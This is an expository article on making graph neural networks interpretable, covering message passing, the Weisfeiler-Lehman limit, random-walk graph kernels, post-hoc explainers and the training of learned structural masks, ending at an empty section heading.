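# Interpretability of graph neural networks through learned structural masks and subgraph filters

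## Graph neural networks and why their features are hard to read

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and links between them, called edges. Chemists use these models to predict whether a molecule is toxic, and biologists use them to sort proteins. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls them "the default model class" for data with relational structure. Their predictions are often good, but a trained model is a stack of tables of numbers, and nothing in it looks like a ring, a chain or a chemical group. To make the models easier to interpret, some researchers build networks whose parameters are themselves small graphs, so that anyone can draw what the network learned. Others train a network to pick out part of each input graph and present that part as the reason for its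 prediction.

### A molecule as two matrices

Without its hydrogens, nitrobenzene can be drawn as a graph with nine nodes (atoms) and nine edges (bonds). Six carbons form a ring, a nitrogen is bonded to one of them, and two oxygens are bonded to the nitrogen. If the atoms are numbered in any order, the adjacency matrix $A$ is a 9×9 table with a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond and a 0 elsewhere. A second matrix $X$ holds the node attributes, with one row per atom and one column per element. Here $X$ is 9×3, and every carbon has the row (1, 0, 0).

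In graph classification, a model is trained on many such graphs, each with a class label, and has to predict the label of a new graph. For molecules, the label might be "mutagenic" (causes genetic mutations) or "not mutagenic". The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary. Renumbering them turns $A$ into $PAP^\top$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, and the prediction has to stay the same for every $P$. In *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks*, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020) count this requirement among the main design problems in the field.

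### Message passing and pooling

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of one scheme, which they named message passing. Each node $v$ starts with its row of $X$ as its vector $h_v^{(0)}$. In every layer the model combines the vectors of the node's neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ into one, then uses the result to update the node's own vector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ as

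$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

After $k$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ edges of it. A pooling step, also called the readout, then merges all the node vectors into one vector for the graph, often by summing them. The prediction head turns that vector into a class.

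The learned part sits inside AGGREGATE and COMBINE. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular version, the whole layer is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W \cdot \mathrm{MEAN}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}\}\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training changes $W$ and nothing else. If the vectors have 64 entries, $W$ is a 64×64 table of 4,096 numbers, and each row is a recipe for mixing 64 incoming entries into one outgoing entry. No entry of $W$ stands for an atom or a bond. The graph enters the computation only through $\mathcal{N}(v)$, which comes from the input.

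More elaborate versions have the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues describe a model that learns a separate matrix for each edge type, so a molecule's double bonds would have their own matrix. But that matrix is still a table of weights for mixing features, and nobody could recognise a double bond in it. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis open their paper by complaining that networks for graphs use fully connected layers, when one would expect their parameters to be graphs.

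The first layer of a convolutional image network slides a small filter, say 7×7 pixels in three colours, over a photograph and takes the inner product of the filter with each patch. The filter has the same format as the patch, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. In trained networks, many of these pictures show stripes at some angle or blobs of colour. In *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*, Cosmo, Minello and colleagues (2021) start by comparing graph networks with image networks. They say the main drawback of graph networks in this comparison is that there is no straightforward way to connect an output to structural patterns in the input. Image networks are somewhat less readable than this comparison suggests, because filters in deeper layers act on the outputs of earlier layers and are no more a picture than $W$ is.

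### Two triangles and a hexagon

Besides being hard to read, the features of a message-passing network cannot represent certain patterns at all. The standard tool for showing this is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure, or 1-WL test, from 1968. It tries to tell two graphs apart by repeatedly recolouring their nodes. *Geometry-Aware Simplicial Message Passing* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

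$$c_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t)}, \{\{c_u^{(t)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\}\big).$$

The double braces mark a multiset, a collection in which repeats count. HASH assigns a new colour to each distinct combination of a node's own colour and its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some colour at any round, they are different graphs. If the colouring stabilises and the counts still agree, the test has failed to separate them.

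*Topological Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses the simplest pair of graphs that message passing fails to distinguish. One graph is two separate triangles, and the other is a single hexagon. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges.

1. At the start no node has attributes, so all of them get colour *a*. Each graph has six nodes of colour *a*.
2. Every node in a triangle has two neighbours, both *a*. Every node in the hexagon also has two neighbours, both *a*. All twelve nodes therefore get the same new colour, *b*.
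3. Every node is now *b* with two *b* neighbours, so all twelve turn *c*. Each later round repeats this.

The counts never differ, although a child could tell the drawings apart.

Message passing fails on the same pair for the same reason. Xu and colleagues designed the graph isomorphism network (GIN) to distinguish as many graphs as message passing can. It feeds $(1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u} h_u$ into a small neural network, where the sum runs over the neighbours and $\epsilon$ is a number. If every node starts with the value 1, this input is $(1+\epsilon) + 2 = 3 + \epsilon$ at all twelve nodes, because each has two neighbours. The small network therefore returns the same vector at every node, and summing these vectors over the six nodes of each graph gives the same result for both. Training cannot fix this, because any choice of weights maps equal inputs to equal outputs.

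Xu and colleagues proved this in general by induction. Suppose that nodes with equal colours after $k$ rounds also have equal vectors after $k$ layers. If two nodes have the same colour after round $k+1$, they had the same colour and the same multiset of neighbour colours after round $k$. Layer $k+1$ therefore receives the same vectors for both nodes and gives them the same output. So whenever 1-WL fails to separate two graphs, message passing fails too. Conversely, they proved that a network with enough layers separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates, provided that the aggregation, the update and the readout all map different inputs to different outputs.

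Many networks do not reach even that bound. On REDDIT-BINARY, a two-class dataset of online discussion threads, Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature. Networks that average over neighbours scored 50.0%, no better than chance, while GIN, which sums over neighbours, scored 92.4%.

The same problem occurs even when both graphs are connected. In a pair that Cosmo and colleagues discuss, one graph is two triangles joined by an edge, and the other is two squares that share a side.

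After $k$ layers, a node's vector summarises a tree with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, and their neighbours below them, down to depth $k$. The same node can appear more than once. This limits what the vector can represent. Every node in a triangle or a hexagon has two neighbours, so both shapes produce the same tree, in which the root has two children and each child has two more. On graphs without attributes, therefore, no feature of a standard network can mean "this node lies on a triangle". Atom types distinguish many such cases in real molecules, so the limit matters less often there, but rings are still a large part of how chemists describe molecules.

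Some methods get past the bound. *Topological Graph Neural Networks* adds counts of connected pieces and independent loops, which are 2 and 2 for the two triangles and 1 and 1 for the hexagon. *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) develops an edge-based variant that distinguishes two 16-node graphs in which every node has six neighbours and lies on six triangles. Being able to distinguish more graphs does not make the weight matrices easier to read.

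### Graph kernels

Before neural networks took over, the usual way to classify graphs was to compare them with each other directly. A graph kernel is a function $K$ of two graphs for which some map $\phi$ from graphs to vectors exists with

$$K(G, G') = \phi(G)^\top \phi(G').$$

In other words, $K$ is an inner product in some feature space. Equivalently, $K$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that the matrix of pairwise values for any finite list of graphs has no negative eigenvalue. The vectors $\phi(G)$ may be very long, and many algorithms compute $K$ without constructing them. Kernels differ in what they count, such as walks, shortest paths or small subgraphs.

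The Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel counts the colours from the procedure above. With the starting colours and one round of updates, the two triangles and the hexagon both have $\phi = (6, 6)$, for six nodes of colour *a* and then six of colour *b*. The kernel value between them is $36 + 36 = 72$, the same as the value of the hexagon with itself, so this kernel cannot separate the pair either. A kernel that counts triangles can separate them, because it has $\phi = 2$ for the two triangles and $\phi = 0$ for the hexagon. The choice of kernel therefore determines which differences between graphs the model can use.

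A kernel value is not always a measure of similarity, as Cosmo and colleagues warn in a footnote, though people often read it as one. With the colour-counting kernel, for example, a ring of twelve nodes has $\phi = (12, 12)$, so its value with the hexagon is 144. This is twice the hexagon's value with itself, because the ring has twice as many nodes. Without some correction for size, a high value is weak evidence of a close match.

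Kernels did well in practice, usually with a support vector machine, a classifier that needs only inner products between examples. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis compared methods on ten datasets, and the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel came first on four, ahead of every neural network they tested. But the kernel fixes the features in advance, whatever the task. They proposed keeping the kernel and making one of the two graphs it compares trainable. The network stores a few small graphs, scores each input against them, and adjusts them during training.

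### Explaining a network after training

The more common response to unreadable weights has been to explain individual predictions after training, using methods called post-hoc explainers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) presented GNNExplainer as the first general post-hoc explainer for graph networks. It freezes the trained network and, for one input graph, learns a matrix $M$ with a number for every edge. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps these numbers to between 0 and 1, and multiplying them entry by entry with the adjacency matrix $A$ gives a weighted copy of the graph, $A \odot \sigma(M)$. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ until the frozen network, run on the weighted copy, gives its original prediction with high probability, while penalty terms push the mask to be small and its values towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the weak edges, and the remaining subgraph is the explanation.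 The method uses continuous weights because a graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ possible sets of edges to keep, far too many to try. On molecules with known mutagenic effects, it highlighted carbon rings and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associate with mutagenicity.

GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) replaces these optimisations with one explainer network, PGExplainer, which computes each edge's weight from the vectors of its two endpoints. Once trained, PGExplainer handles new graphs without further fitting. For graph classification, the paper reports a relative improvement in AUC of up to 24.7% over the leading baseline. AUC here measures how well the edge weights rank the true edges above the rest.

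Post-hoc explanations come from a second optimisation. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026) object in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* that such methods don't guarantee faithfulness, so the part they highlight may not be what the network used. Each explanation also covers only one input or, with PGExplainer, a population of inputs through a second network that is itself opaque. Some researchers instead wanted parameters in the form of graphs, which would be the same for every input and take part in the computation.

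*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) compares five models. GIN has no interpretable component. Graph attention networks score how much one node influences another. ProtGNN has prototypes stored as vectors, which someone has to project onto real graphs before inspecting them. Only GKNN (the network of Cosmo and colleagues) and KerGNN have components that are explicit graphs from the start. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024), a review of brain-scan studies, suggests where such graphs could be useful. Researchers studying a poorly understood disorder have no list of known patterns to check an explanation against, and a drawing of what the model learned might give them a new hypothesis.

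### Two kinds of mask, and an unrelated filter

Papers use different names for the small graphs that a model learns. Cosmo and colleagues call them "structural masks", by analogy with the convolution masks of image networks. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis call them "hidden graphs", and papers on KerGNN use "graph filters". Each is a small graph that belongs to the model and has its own nodes, with edges and node labels that are trainable parameters. One with six nodes and no labels has 15 parameters, one per possible edge, and it stays the same whichever graph the model is given. From here on, *structural mask* refers to any such graph.

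An *input mask* is a set of weights over the nodes or edges of one input graph, marking the part that the model is meant to use. GNNExplainer's $\sigma(M)$ is an input mask with one weight for each edge of its input graph, and it has no meaning for any other graph. Confusingly, Ying and colleagues call these "structural masks" to distinguish them from masks over node features.

In signal processing, "graph filter" has an older meaning. There it is an operator, rather than a graph, that strengthens some frequencies of a signal on a graph and damps others. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, play the role of frequencies. They lie between 0 and 2, rising from patterns that change little from a node to its neighbours to patterns that flip. The filter is often a polynomial $p(L)$. Tremblay and colleagues learn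 such a polynomial and interpret it, but they plot it as a curve over frequency, which does not show structures such as rings.

### The datasets

Studies in this literature reuse the same few datasets. Researchers usually take the real ones from *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), a collection of more than 120 datasets, but ZINC and the synthetic BA-2Motifs come from elsewhere. The descriptions below follow Xu and colleagues and Cosmo and colleagues, except for BA-2Motifs, which Luo and colleagues introduced.

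| Dataset | Graphs | What one graph is | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | A nitro compound | Mutagenic effect on *Salmonella* |
| PTC | 344 | A chemical compound | Carcinogenicity in rats |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | A chemical compound | Activity against tumour cells |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | A protein | Enzyme or not |
| ENZYMES | 600 | An enzyme's folded structure | Which of six enzyme classes |
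| IMDB-BINARY, IMDB-MULTI | 1,000 and 1,500 | An actor's circle of co-stars | Film genre (two or three classes) |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | A physicist's circle of co-authors | Which of three fields |
| ZINC | 12,000 (subset) | A drug-like molecule | Constrained solubility, a number |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | A random graph with a planted motif | Which motif |

MUTAG is so small that each test fold in ten-fold cross-validation has about 18 molecules, and a single molecule changes the fold's accuracy by more than five percentage points. Xu and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy for GIN with a standard deviation of 5.6, which is a good reason to ignore differences of a point or two between models. Papers also use the name inconsistently. Ying and colleagues use "MUTAG" for a different set of 4,337 molecules, which *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls Mutagenicity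 in its text and MUTAG in its table of dataset sizes.

Xu and colleagues describe the nodes in PROTEINS as secondary structure elements, while Cosmo and colleagues describe them as amino acids. The first description fits the three node labels (helix, sheet and turn) and the average graph size of only 39 nodes. A node in a drawing of something learned on PROTEINS therefore represents a whole stretch of the protein chain. The IMDB graphs have no node attributes, so a model has to work from the connections alone. All the actors in a film are linked to one another, so these graphs contain many cliques, groups in which every node connects to every other.

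BA-2Motifs is the only dataset in the table whose labels depend on a motif that its creators inserted. Each graph consists of a random Barabási-Albert graph, in which a few nodes have many links, with either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle for a roof) or a five-node cycle attached. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses 500 graphs per class, gives every node the same feature, and reaches 100% test accuracy with a three-layer GIN. The classes are easy to tell apart because the house has nodes of degree three and the plain cycle has none. Researchers use the dataset to check whether an explanation identifies the motif.

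## How an input is compared with a learned small graph

To make a prediction, a network with structural masks first scores the input against every mask. Each score is a graph kernel value, also called a kernel response. Most of these networks use a random-walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common. A walk is a sequence of nodes in which each node shares an edge with the next. It may revisit nodes, and its length is the number of steps.

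### Counting common walks

When nodes have no labels, any walk in one graph matches any walk of the same length in the other, so the kernel counts pairs of walks. The direct product graph $G_\times$ turns each pair into a single walk. Its nodes are all pairs $(v, v')$ with $v$ from $G$ and $v'$ from $G'$. An edge joins $(v, v')$ to $(u, u')$ if $G$ has an edge between $v$ and $u$ and $G'$ has an edge between $v'$ and $u'$. One step in the product graph is therefore one step in both graphs at once. If $A_\times$ is the adjacency matrix of $G_\times$, entry $(i,j)$ of $A_\times^p$ is the number of walks of length $p$ from node $i$ to node $j$. Adding up all the entries gives the number of common walks:

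$$k^{(p)}(G,G') = \sum_{i,j} \big[A_\times^p\big]_{ij}, \qquad K(G,G') = \sum_{p=0}^{P} \lambda_p\, k^{(p)}(G,G').$$

The second formula is the $P$-step random-walk kernel, with a positive weight $\lambda_p$ for each walk length $p$. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis keep $k^{(0)}, k^{(1)}, \dots, k^{(P)}$ as separate features instead of summing them.

Take a triangle as the mask and a path of three nodes as the input.

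- **Length 0.** A walk of length 0 is a single node. The product graph has 3 × 3 = 9 nodes, so there are 9 common walks.
- **Length 1.** Each of the triangle's three edges pairs with each of the path's two edges in two ways, which makes 12 edges in the product graph. A walk can cross each one in either direction, so there are 24.
- **Length 2.** The number of two-step walks through a given middle node is the square of its degree, and degrees multiply in the product graph. Six product nodes have degree 2 × 1 = 2 and three have degree 2 × 2 = 4, so there are 6 × 4 + 3 × 16 = 72.

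Kriege (2022) points out in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Walking* that unlabelled graphs can be compared without a product graph, by multiplying their separate walk counts. The triangle has 3, 6 and 12 walks of length 0, 1 and 2, and the path has 3, 4 and 6. Multiplying the counts for each length gives 9, 24 and 72 again. Comparing the triangle with another triangle gives 9, 36 and 144.

A triangle mask and a path mask both respond more strongly to a triangle than to a path. The path mask's responses are 9, 24 and 72 to the triangle, and 9, 16 and 36 to another path. The response is the product of the mask's walk count and the input's, so every unlabelled mask responds more strongly to whichever input has more walks, and masks with equal walk counts are interchangeable. A strong response from a path mask is therefore not evidence that the input looks like a path.

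The edges in Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis's masks can have any non-negative weight, and each walk counts as the product of the weights along it. If every edge of the triangle mask had weight 0.5, the 24 walks of length 1 would contribute 12 and the 72 walks of length 2 would contribute 18.

### Adding node attributes

The classical kernel, as Kriege defines it, keeps only the product nodes $(v, v')$ whose two labels agree, then counts pairs of walks with the same sequence of labels. Requiring labels to match exactly is too strict for a mask with trainable real-valued attributes, which would almost never equal an input's attributes.

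Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis use similarities instead. If the rows of $X$ hold the attributes of the input's $n$ nodes and the rows of $Z$ hold those of the mask's $c$ nodes, the $c \times n$ matrix $S = ZX^\top$ holds the inner product of every mask node with every input node. Stacking the columns of $S$ gives a vector $s$ with one entry per node of the product graph. The kernel becomes

$$k^{(p)} = \sum_{i,j} s_i\, s_j \big[A_\times^p\big]_{ij} = s^\top A_\times^p\, s.$$

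Each common walk is now weighted by the product of the similarities at its start and end. If every entry of $s$ is 1, this reduces to the plain count.

The nodes in between do not affect this weighting. Lee, Zhao and Akoglu (2024), in *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel*, identify this as a flaw. Suppose that a mask is the chain O–N–O, as in a nitro group, with atom types as attributes. The value of $s^\top A_\times^2 s$ is 20 when the mask is compared with an identical fragment and still 16 when it is compared with O–C–O, because a two-step walk from oxygen to oxygen counts as a match regardless of the atom in the middle.

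Lee and colleagues move the similarities inside the power:

$$k_+^{(p)} = \mathbf{1}^\top \big(s s^\top \odot A_\times\big)^p\, \mathbf{1},$$

where $\odot$ is again the entry-by-entry product and $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. Now every pair of nodes along the walk has to match. The identical fragment still scores 20, but O–C–O scores 0.

The older formula can also separate the two fragments if the network keeps the scores for different walk lengths separate, because walks of length 1 have no middle node and give a score of 8 for one fragment and 0 for the other. That may be why the repair does little to improve accuracy. When Lee and colleagues put their kernel into KerGNN, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points on eight of ten classification datasets and fell by 3.3 points on ENZYMES.

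Adding the counts for different walk lengths also lets the longest walks dominate the sum, because longer walks are more numerous. When a triangle is compared with itself, for example, the count quadruples at every step. Lee and colleagues therefore rescale each step with a learned normalisation. This cut their kernel's mean error from 0.121 to 0.080 in a test of predicting a normalised count of triangles.

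### The same pair under two other kernels

The random-walk kernel is popular in these networks mainly because it is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the masks. Cosmo and colleagues instead train by trying small edits to each mask, which lets them use any graph kernel. Two common kernels score the triangle and the path quite differently.

Under the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, all nodes have the same colour at round 0, so the triangle and the path share 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of same-coloured nodes. In round 1, every triangle node has two neighbours, but only the middle node of the path does, which leaves 3 × 1 = 3 pairs. In round 2, the middle node's colour also differs from the triangle's because its neighbours are end nodes, so no pairs match. The total is 12. Comparing the triangle with itself gives 9 pairs in each round, or 27 in total.

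A graphlet kernel counts small subgraphs, called graphlets. Kriege includes a version that uses connected subgraphs of three nodes. Without labels, there are only two kinds, the triangle and the path. If the kernel counts each subgraph with all the edges between its nodes, the triangle has the feature vector (1, 0) and the path has (0, 1), so their inner product is 0.

| Kernel | Triangle and triangle | Triangle and path | Path and path |
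|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, length 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Random walk, length 1 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Random walk, length 2 | 144 | 72 | 36 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman, rounds 0 to 2 | 27 | 12 | 19 |
| Three-node graphlets | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With either of these kernels, a path mask responds more to a path than to a triangle, which makes its response easier to interpret. But a kernel that sharply separates one pair of graphs is not necessarily better for classification. In Kriege's experiments with support vector machines, the graphlet kernel was less accurate than the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel on all eight datasets. Cosmo and colleagues tried five kernels on MUTAG, found that the choice mattered, and used Weisfeiler-Lehman for their main results.

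### Whole graphs or neighbourhoods

The network of Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis compares the whole input with each mask. With $N$ masks and walks up to length $P$, every input, whatever its size, becomes a table of $N(P+1)$ numbers. The table does not show where in the input the matching walks are.

Feng, You and colleagues (2022), in *KerGNNs*, compare each mask with the surroundings of one node at a time. So do Cosmo and colleagues, whose 2021 preprint became a journal article in 2024. For structural mask $\mathcal{M}_i$ and node $v$, the response is

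$$z_i(v) = K\big(\mathcal{M}_i,\, \mathcal{N}^r(v)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}^r(v)$ is the subgraph made of $v$, all nodes within $r$ edges of it, and all edges between those nodes. Comparing every node's subgraph with every mask gives each node a vector of responses. Cosmo and colleagues call the operation graph kernel convolution, since it applies each mask to every neighbourhood as image convolution applies a filter to every patch. The values of $z_i$ for one mask can be drawn as a map over the input.

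On such a map, a node can score higher without matching the mask better. In the graph of two triangles joined by an edge, each node lies on exactly one triangle. With a triangle mask and walks of length 1, the two nodes on the joining edge score 48 and the other four score 36, because the neighbourhoods of the joining nodes contain one extra edge. The graphlet kernel would give all six nodes the same score.

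The radius $r$ limits the size of the pattern that a single comparison can cover. For an atom on a plain six-membered ring, $\mathcal{N}^1(v)$ is a path of three atoms and $\mathcal{N}^2(v)$ is a path of five. The neighbourhood includes the sixth atom and closes the ring only when $r$ reaches 3. Feng and colleagues use $r = 1$ unless they state otherwise, and at that radius no neighbourhood compared in a single layer contains a whole benzene ring. Cosmo and colleagues try radii from 1 to 3.

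A larger radius is not always better. In social networks, a few steps reach almost everyone, so every node has nearly the same neighbourhood. Cosmo and colleagues give this as one reason their model is poorly suited to such graphs.

Even with a small radius, $z_i(v)$ counts walks anywhere in the neighbourhood, including walks that never touch $v$. Feng and colleagues consider this an advantage over an earlier network that used only walks from the central node, because it covers more of the local structure. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* instead introduces XGKN, a network whose kernel counts only walks that start at $v$, so that the response can be used to measure how much $v$ itself matters. With a triangle mask, a node on a triangle then scores 3, 12 and 48 for walks of length 0, 1 and 2, while the middle node of a path scores 3, 12 and 24. The scores first differ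 at length 2 because it takes two steps from $v$ to cross the edge between its neighbours.

These layers can be stacked. In KerGNN, the response vectors of one layer become the node attributes of the next. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel requires discrete labels, so Cosmo and colleagues first group the vectors by k-means clustering and use the cluster number as the label. The nodes of a mask in a later layer are therefore labelled by earlier responses rather than by atom types, which makes a drawing of the mask much harder to interpret.

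### Edges among neighbours

Message passing ignores links between a node's neighbours, but $\mathcal{N}^1(v)$ keeps them. This is enough to separate the two triangles from the hexagon, which the 1-WL test and message passing cannot do. Every node's neighbourhood is a triangle in the first graph and a three-node path in the hexagon. With a triangle mask and walks of length 1, each node scores 36 in the two triangles and 24 in the hexagon, so the sums over six nodes are 216 and 144.

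Comparing a mask with each whole graph does not separate the two graphs here. Every node in both has two neighbours, so each graph has $6 \times 2^p$ walks of length $p$, and any mask gives both the same response. Kriege's results imply that this holds more widely, because nodes with the same Weisfeiler-Lehman colour after $\ell$ rounds also have the same collection of labelled walks up to length $\ell$. If 1-WL cannot separate two graphs, a random-walk comparison of the whole graphs cannot either. The advantage therefore comes from cutting out neighbourhoods, not from learning the masks.

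A radius of 1 gives no such advantage on graphs without triangles. In these graphs, no two neighbours of a node are linked, so $\mathcal{N}^1(v)$ is a star determined by the node's label and the labels of its neighbours, which 1-WL and message passing already use. Most molecules have no three-membered rings, so a one-hop network gains little or no expressive power on chemical data. Larger radii help because the neighbourhood can then include longer cycles.

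Feng and colleagues also show that message passing is a special case of their scheme. With a one-node mask and a suitable kernel, the layer reduces to a graph convolutional network layer.

### What the proofs establish

Both papers argue that node-centred comparison is strictly more powerful than 1-WL. Feng and colleagues prove that a network with enough layers separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates, and some pairs that 1-WL does not. The proof requires the same assumption that Xu and colleagues made for message passing, that no step of the network maps different inputs to the same output.

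Two lemmas are meant to show that KerGNN can meet these conditions. One is that the random-walk features of a neighbourhood determine which labels it contains and how often. The other is that some feature vector $\Phi(H)$ has a different inner product with the features of each distinct neighbourhood. But the trainable object is a small graph $H$, and the existence of a suitable vector does not guarantee that any eight-node graph has that vector as its features.

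Cosmo and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. To show that their network can match 1-WL, they assume a set of masks that covers all graphs on $n$ nodes. Even without labels, there are 156 graphs on six nodes and about 12 million on ten, while their experiments use at most 32 masks. To show that the network can detect triangles, they use a full set of star-shaped masks. A neighbourhood with a link between neighbours is not a star, so no star mask gives the maximum response there. This argument requires the network to correct the responses for size, take the highest at each node, and then take the minimum over the nodes. In their experiments, the network sums the responses instead.

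The proofs are about masks that could exist, but training may not find them. The two-triangle example is better evidence, because it needs only one small mask and ordinary summing.

Kriege's experiments suggest that working node by node is useful in practice too. He built a kernel that groups walks by their starting node before comparing them, and used it with a support vector machine and no learned masks. On ENZYMES, its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary random-walk kernel, and on NCI1 it was 85.5%, compared with 75.4%. Both results slightly exceed those of the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. His walk-based node labels are weaker than Weisfeiler-Lehman colours in theory, but they distinguished just as many graphs in the datasets he tested.

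### Computational cost

The product graph of an 18-atom molecule and a six-node mask has 108 nodes, so $A_\times$ has 11,664 entries. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis avoid building it. The adjacency matrix of the product graph is the Kronecker product of the two smaller matrices, $A$ for the input and $W$ for the mask, and a standard identity gives

$$s^\top A_\times^p\, s = \sum_{j,k} \big[S \odot (W^p S A^p)\big]_{jk}.$$

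The largest matrix on the right is 18 × 18, and it is mostly zeros. For $N$ masks of $c$ nodes each, $d$ attributes, and an input with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the time is

$$O\big(Pd\,(Nc(c+n)+m)\big).$$

The computation grows linearly with the walk length $P$ and the input size, and quadratically with the mask size. Long walks may not be worth even this modest amount of computation. The version with $P = 1$, which compares only single nodes and edges, beat those with $P = 2$ and $P = 3$ on five of the ten datasets that Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis tested, though the differences were mostly small.

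Matching every node along a walk takes longer if done directly, with time proportional to $mc^2$ per step. Lee and colleagues reorganise the calculation to reduce this to $mc + nc^2$. On NCI1, their kernel added less than a second per training epoch.

Comparing every neighbourhood separately repeats work wherever neighbourhoods overlap. Feng and colleagues put the total computation for KerGNN between $O(n^2)$ and $O(n^3)$, reaching $O(n^3)$ when every node is linked to every other. In molecules, an atom rarely has more than four bonds, so each one-hop neighbourhood has a bounded size and the total grows only roughly in proportion to $n$.

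The running time of Cosmo and colleagues' network is linear in $n$ and polynomial in $r$, with the details depending on the kernel. On a single processor core, its average time per test graph ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 seconds across five datasets. Few graph kernels have versions that run on graphics processors, so the network could not use them to speed up computation as other neural networks do.

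## How the structural masks are trained

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. An edge in an ordinary graph cannot change slightly because it is either present or absent. A mask with six numbered nodes and no labels can be any of $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ graphs. The loss is defined only at these separate graphs, so there is no slope to follow between them, and a network with 16 such masks has far too many combinations to try. Researchers instead let edges take fractional weights, search one edit at a time, or learn a probability for each edge, and this choice determines what a drawing of the trained mask means.

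### Fractional edges

Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis store each mask as a table $W$ with one real number per pair of nodes, and use $\mathrm{ReLU}(W)$ as its adjacency matrix. The random-walk kernel only adds and multiplies entries of this matrix, so edge weights can be fractional, such as 0.37. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, can therefore compute gradients with respect to $W$ through the kernel. For a triangle mask with edge weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ and a three-node path as input, the response for walks of length 1 is $8(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)$, which is 24 when all three weights are 1. Raising one weight by 0.1 raises the response by 0.8.

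Many other kernels don't allow masks to be trained this way. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, for example, checks whether two node colours are equal, and it is undefined for edges with fractional weights such as 0.37. A network could still use such a kernel with masks that stay fixed during training, but Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis expect this to severely limit what the network can express.

The ReLU serves only to make the masks easier to interpret, since the calculation would also work with negative weights. But once a parameter falls below zero, the slope of the ReLU is zero, so the gradient can no longer bring the edge back.

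Without node labels, the gradient also carries little information about shape. For walks of length 1, the gradient is the same for every edge, as the formula above shows, so training strengthens or weakens all edges together. For walks of length 2, an edge's gradient increases with the total edge weight at its two end nodes, so when the loss favours a larger response, edges between already well-connected nodes grow fastest.

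Training usually produces a dense graph whose edges have many different weights. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis draw the graph with these weights, which range from 0.02 to 1.0, printed next to the edges. Lee and colleagues delete the edges with the smallest weights before drawing a mask. In *Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) restrict all weights to between 0 and 1 and draw only edges with weights above 0.5.

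The cut-off can change the graph drawn from a mask. Suppose a four-node mask has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 around a square and 0.4 and 0.3 on the diagonals. A cut-off of 0.5 gives a square, 0.65 gives a path, and 0.35 gives a square with one diagonal. The network uses all six weights, so the two diagonals left out at a cut-off of 0.5 still contribute 19% of the response for walks of length 1.

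Wang and colleagues tested whether training can recover a known graph. They generated a random six-node graph, then trained a mask of the same size to maximise its kernel value with that graph. With the improved random-walk kernel of Lee and colleagues, the mask tended towards a complete graph in which every node feature was 1. They suggest that walks revisiting the same nodes cause this. A simpler reason is that adding an edge can never lower a count of common walks, so if every weight has a maximum of 1, the complete graph always has the highest count. Classification is less prone to this, because the loss can also favour a small response.

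One proposed kernel pairs each input node with at most one mask node and adds up the similarity of each pair's surroundings. Comparing a graph with itself then gives the highest value possible for its size, so extra edges bring no advantage. In the reported examples, the mask recovered both the edges and the features of the target. The drift towards dense masks therefore comes from the choice of kernel as well as from fractional weights.

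Researchers continue to build on the random-walk version. *MoSE* (2025), for instance, combines trainable hidden graphs with a differentiable random-walk kernel.

### One edit at a time

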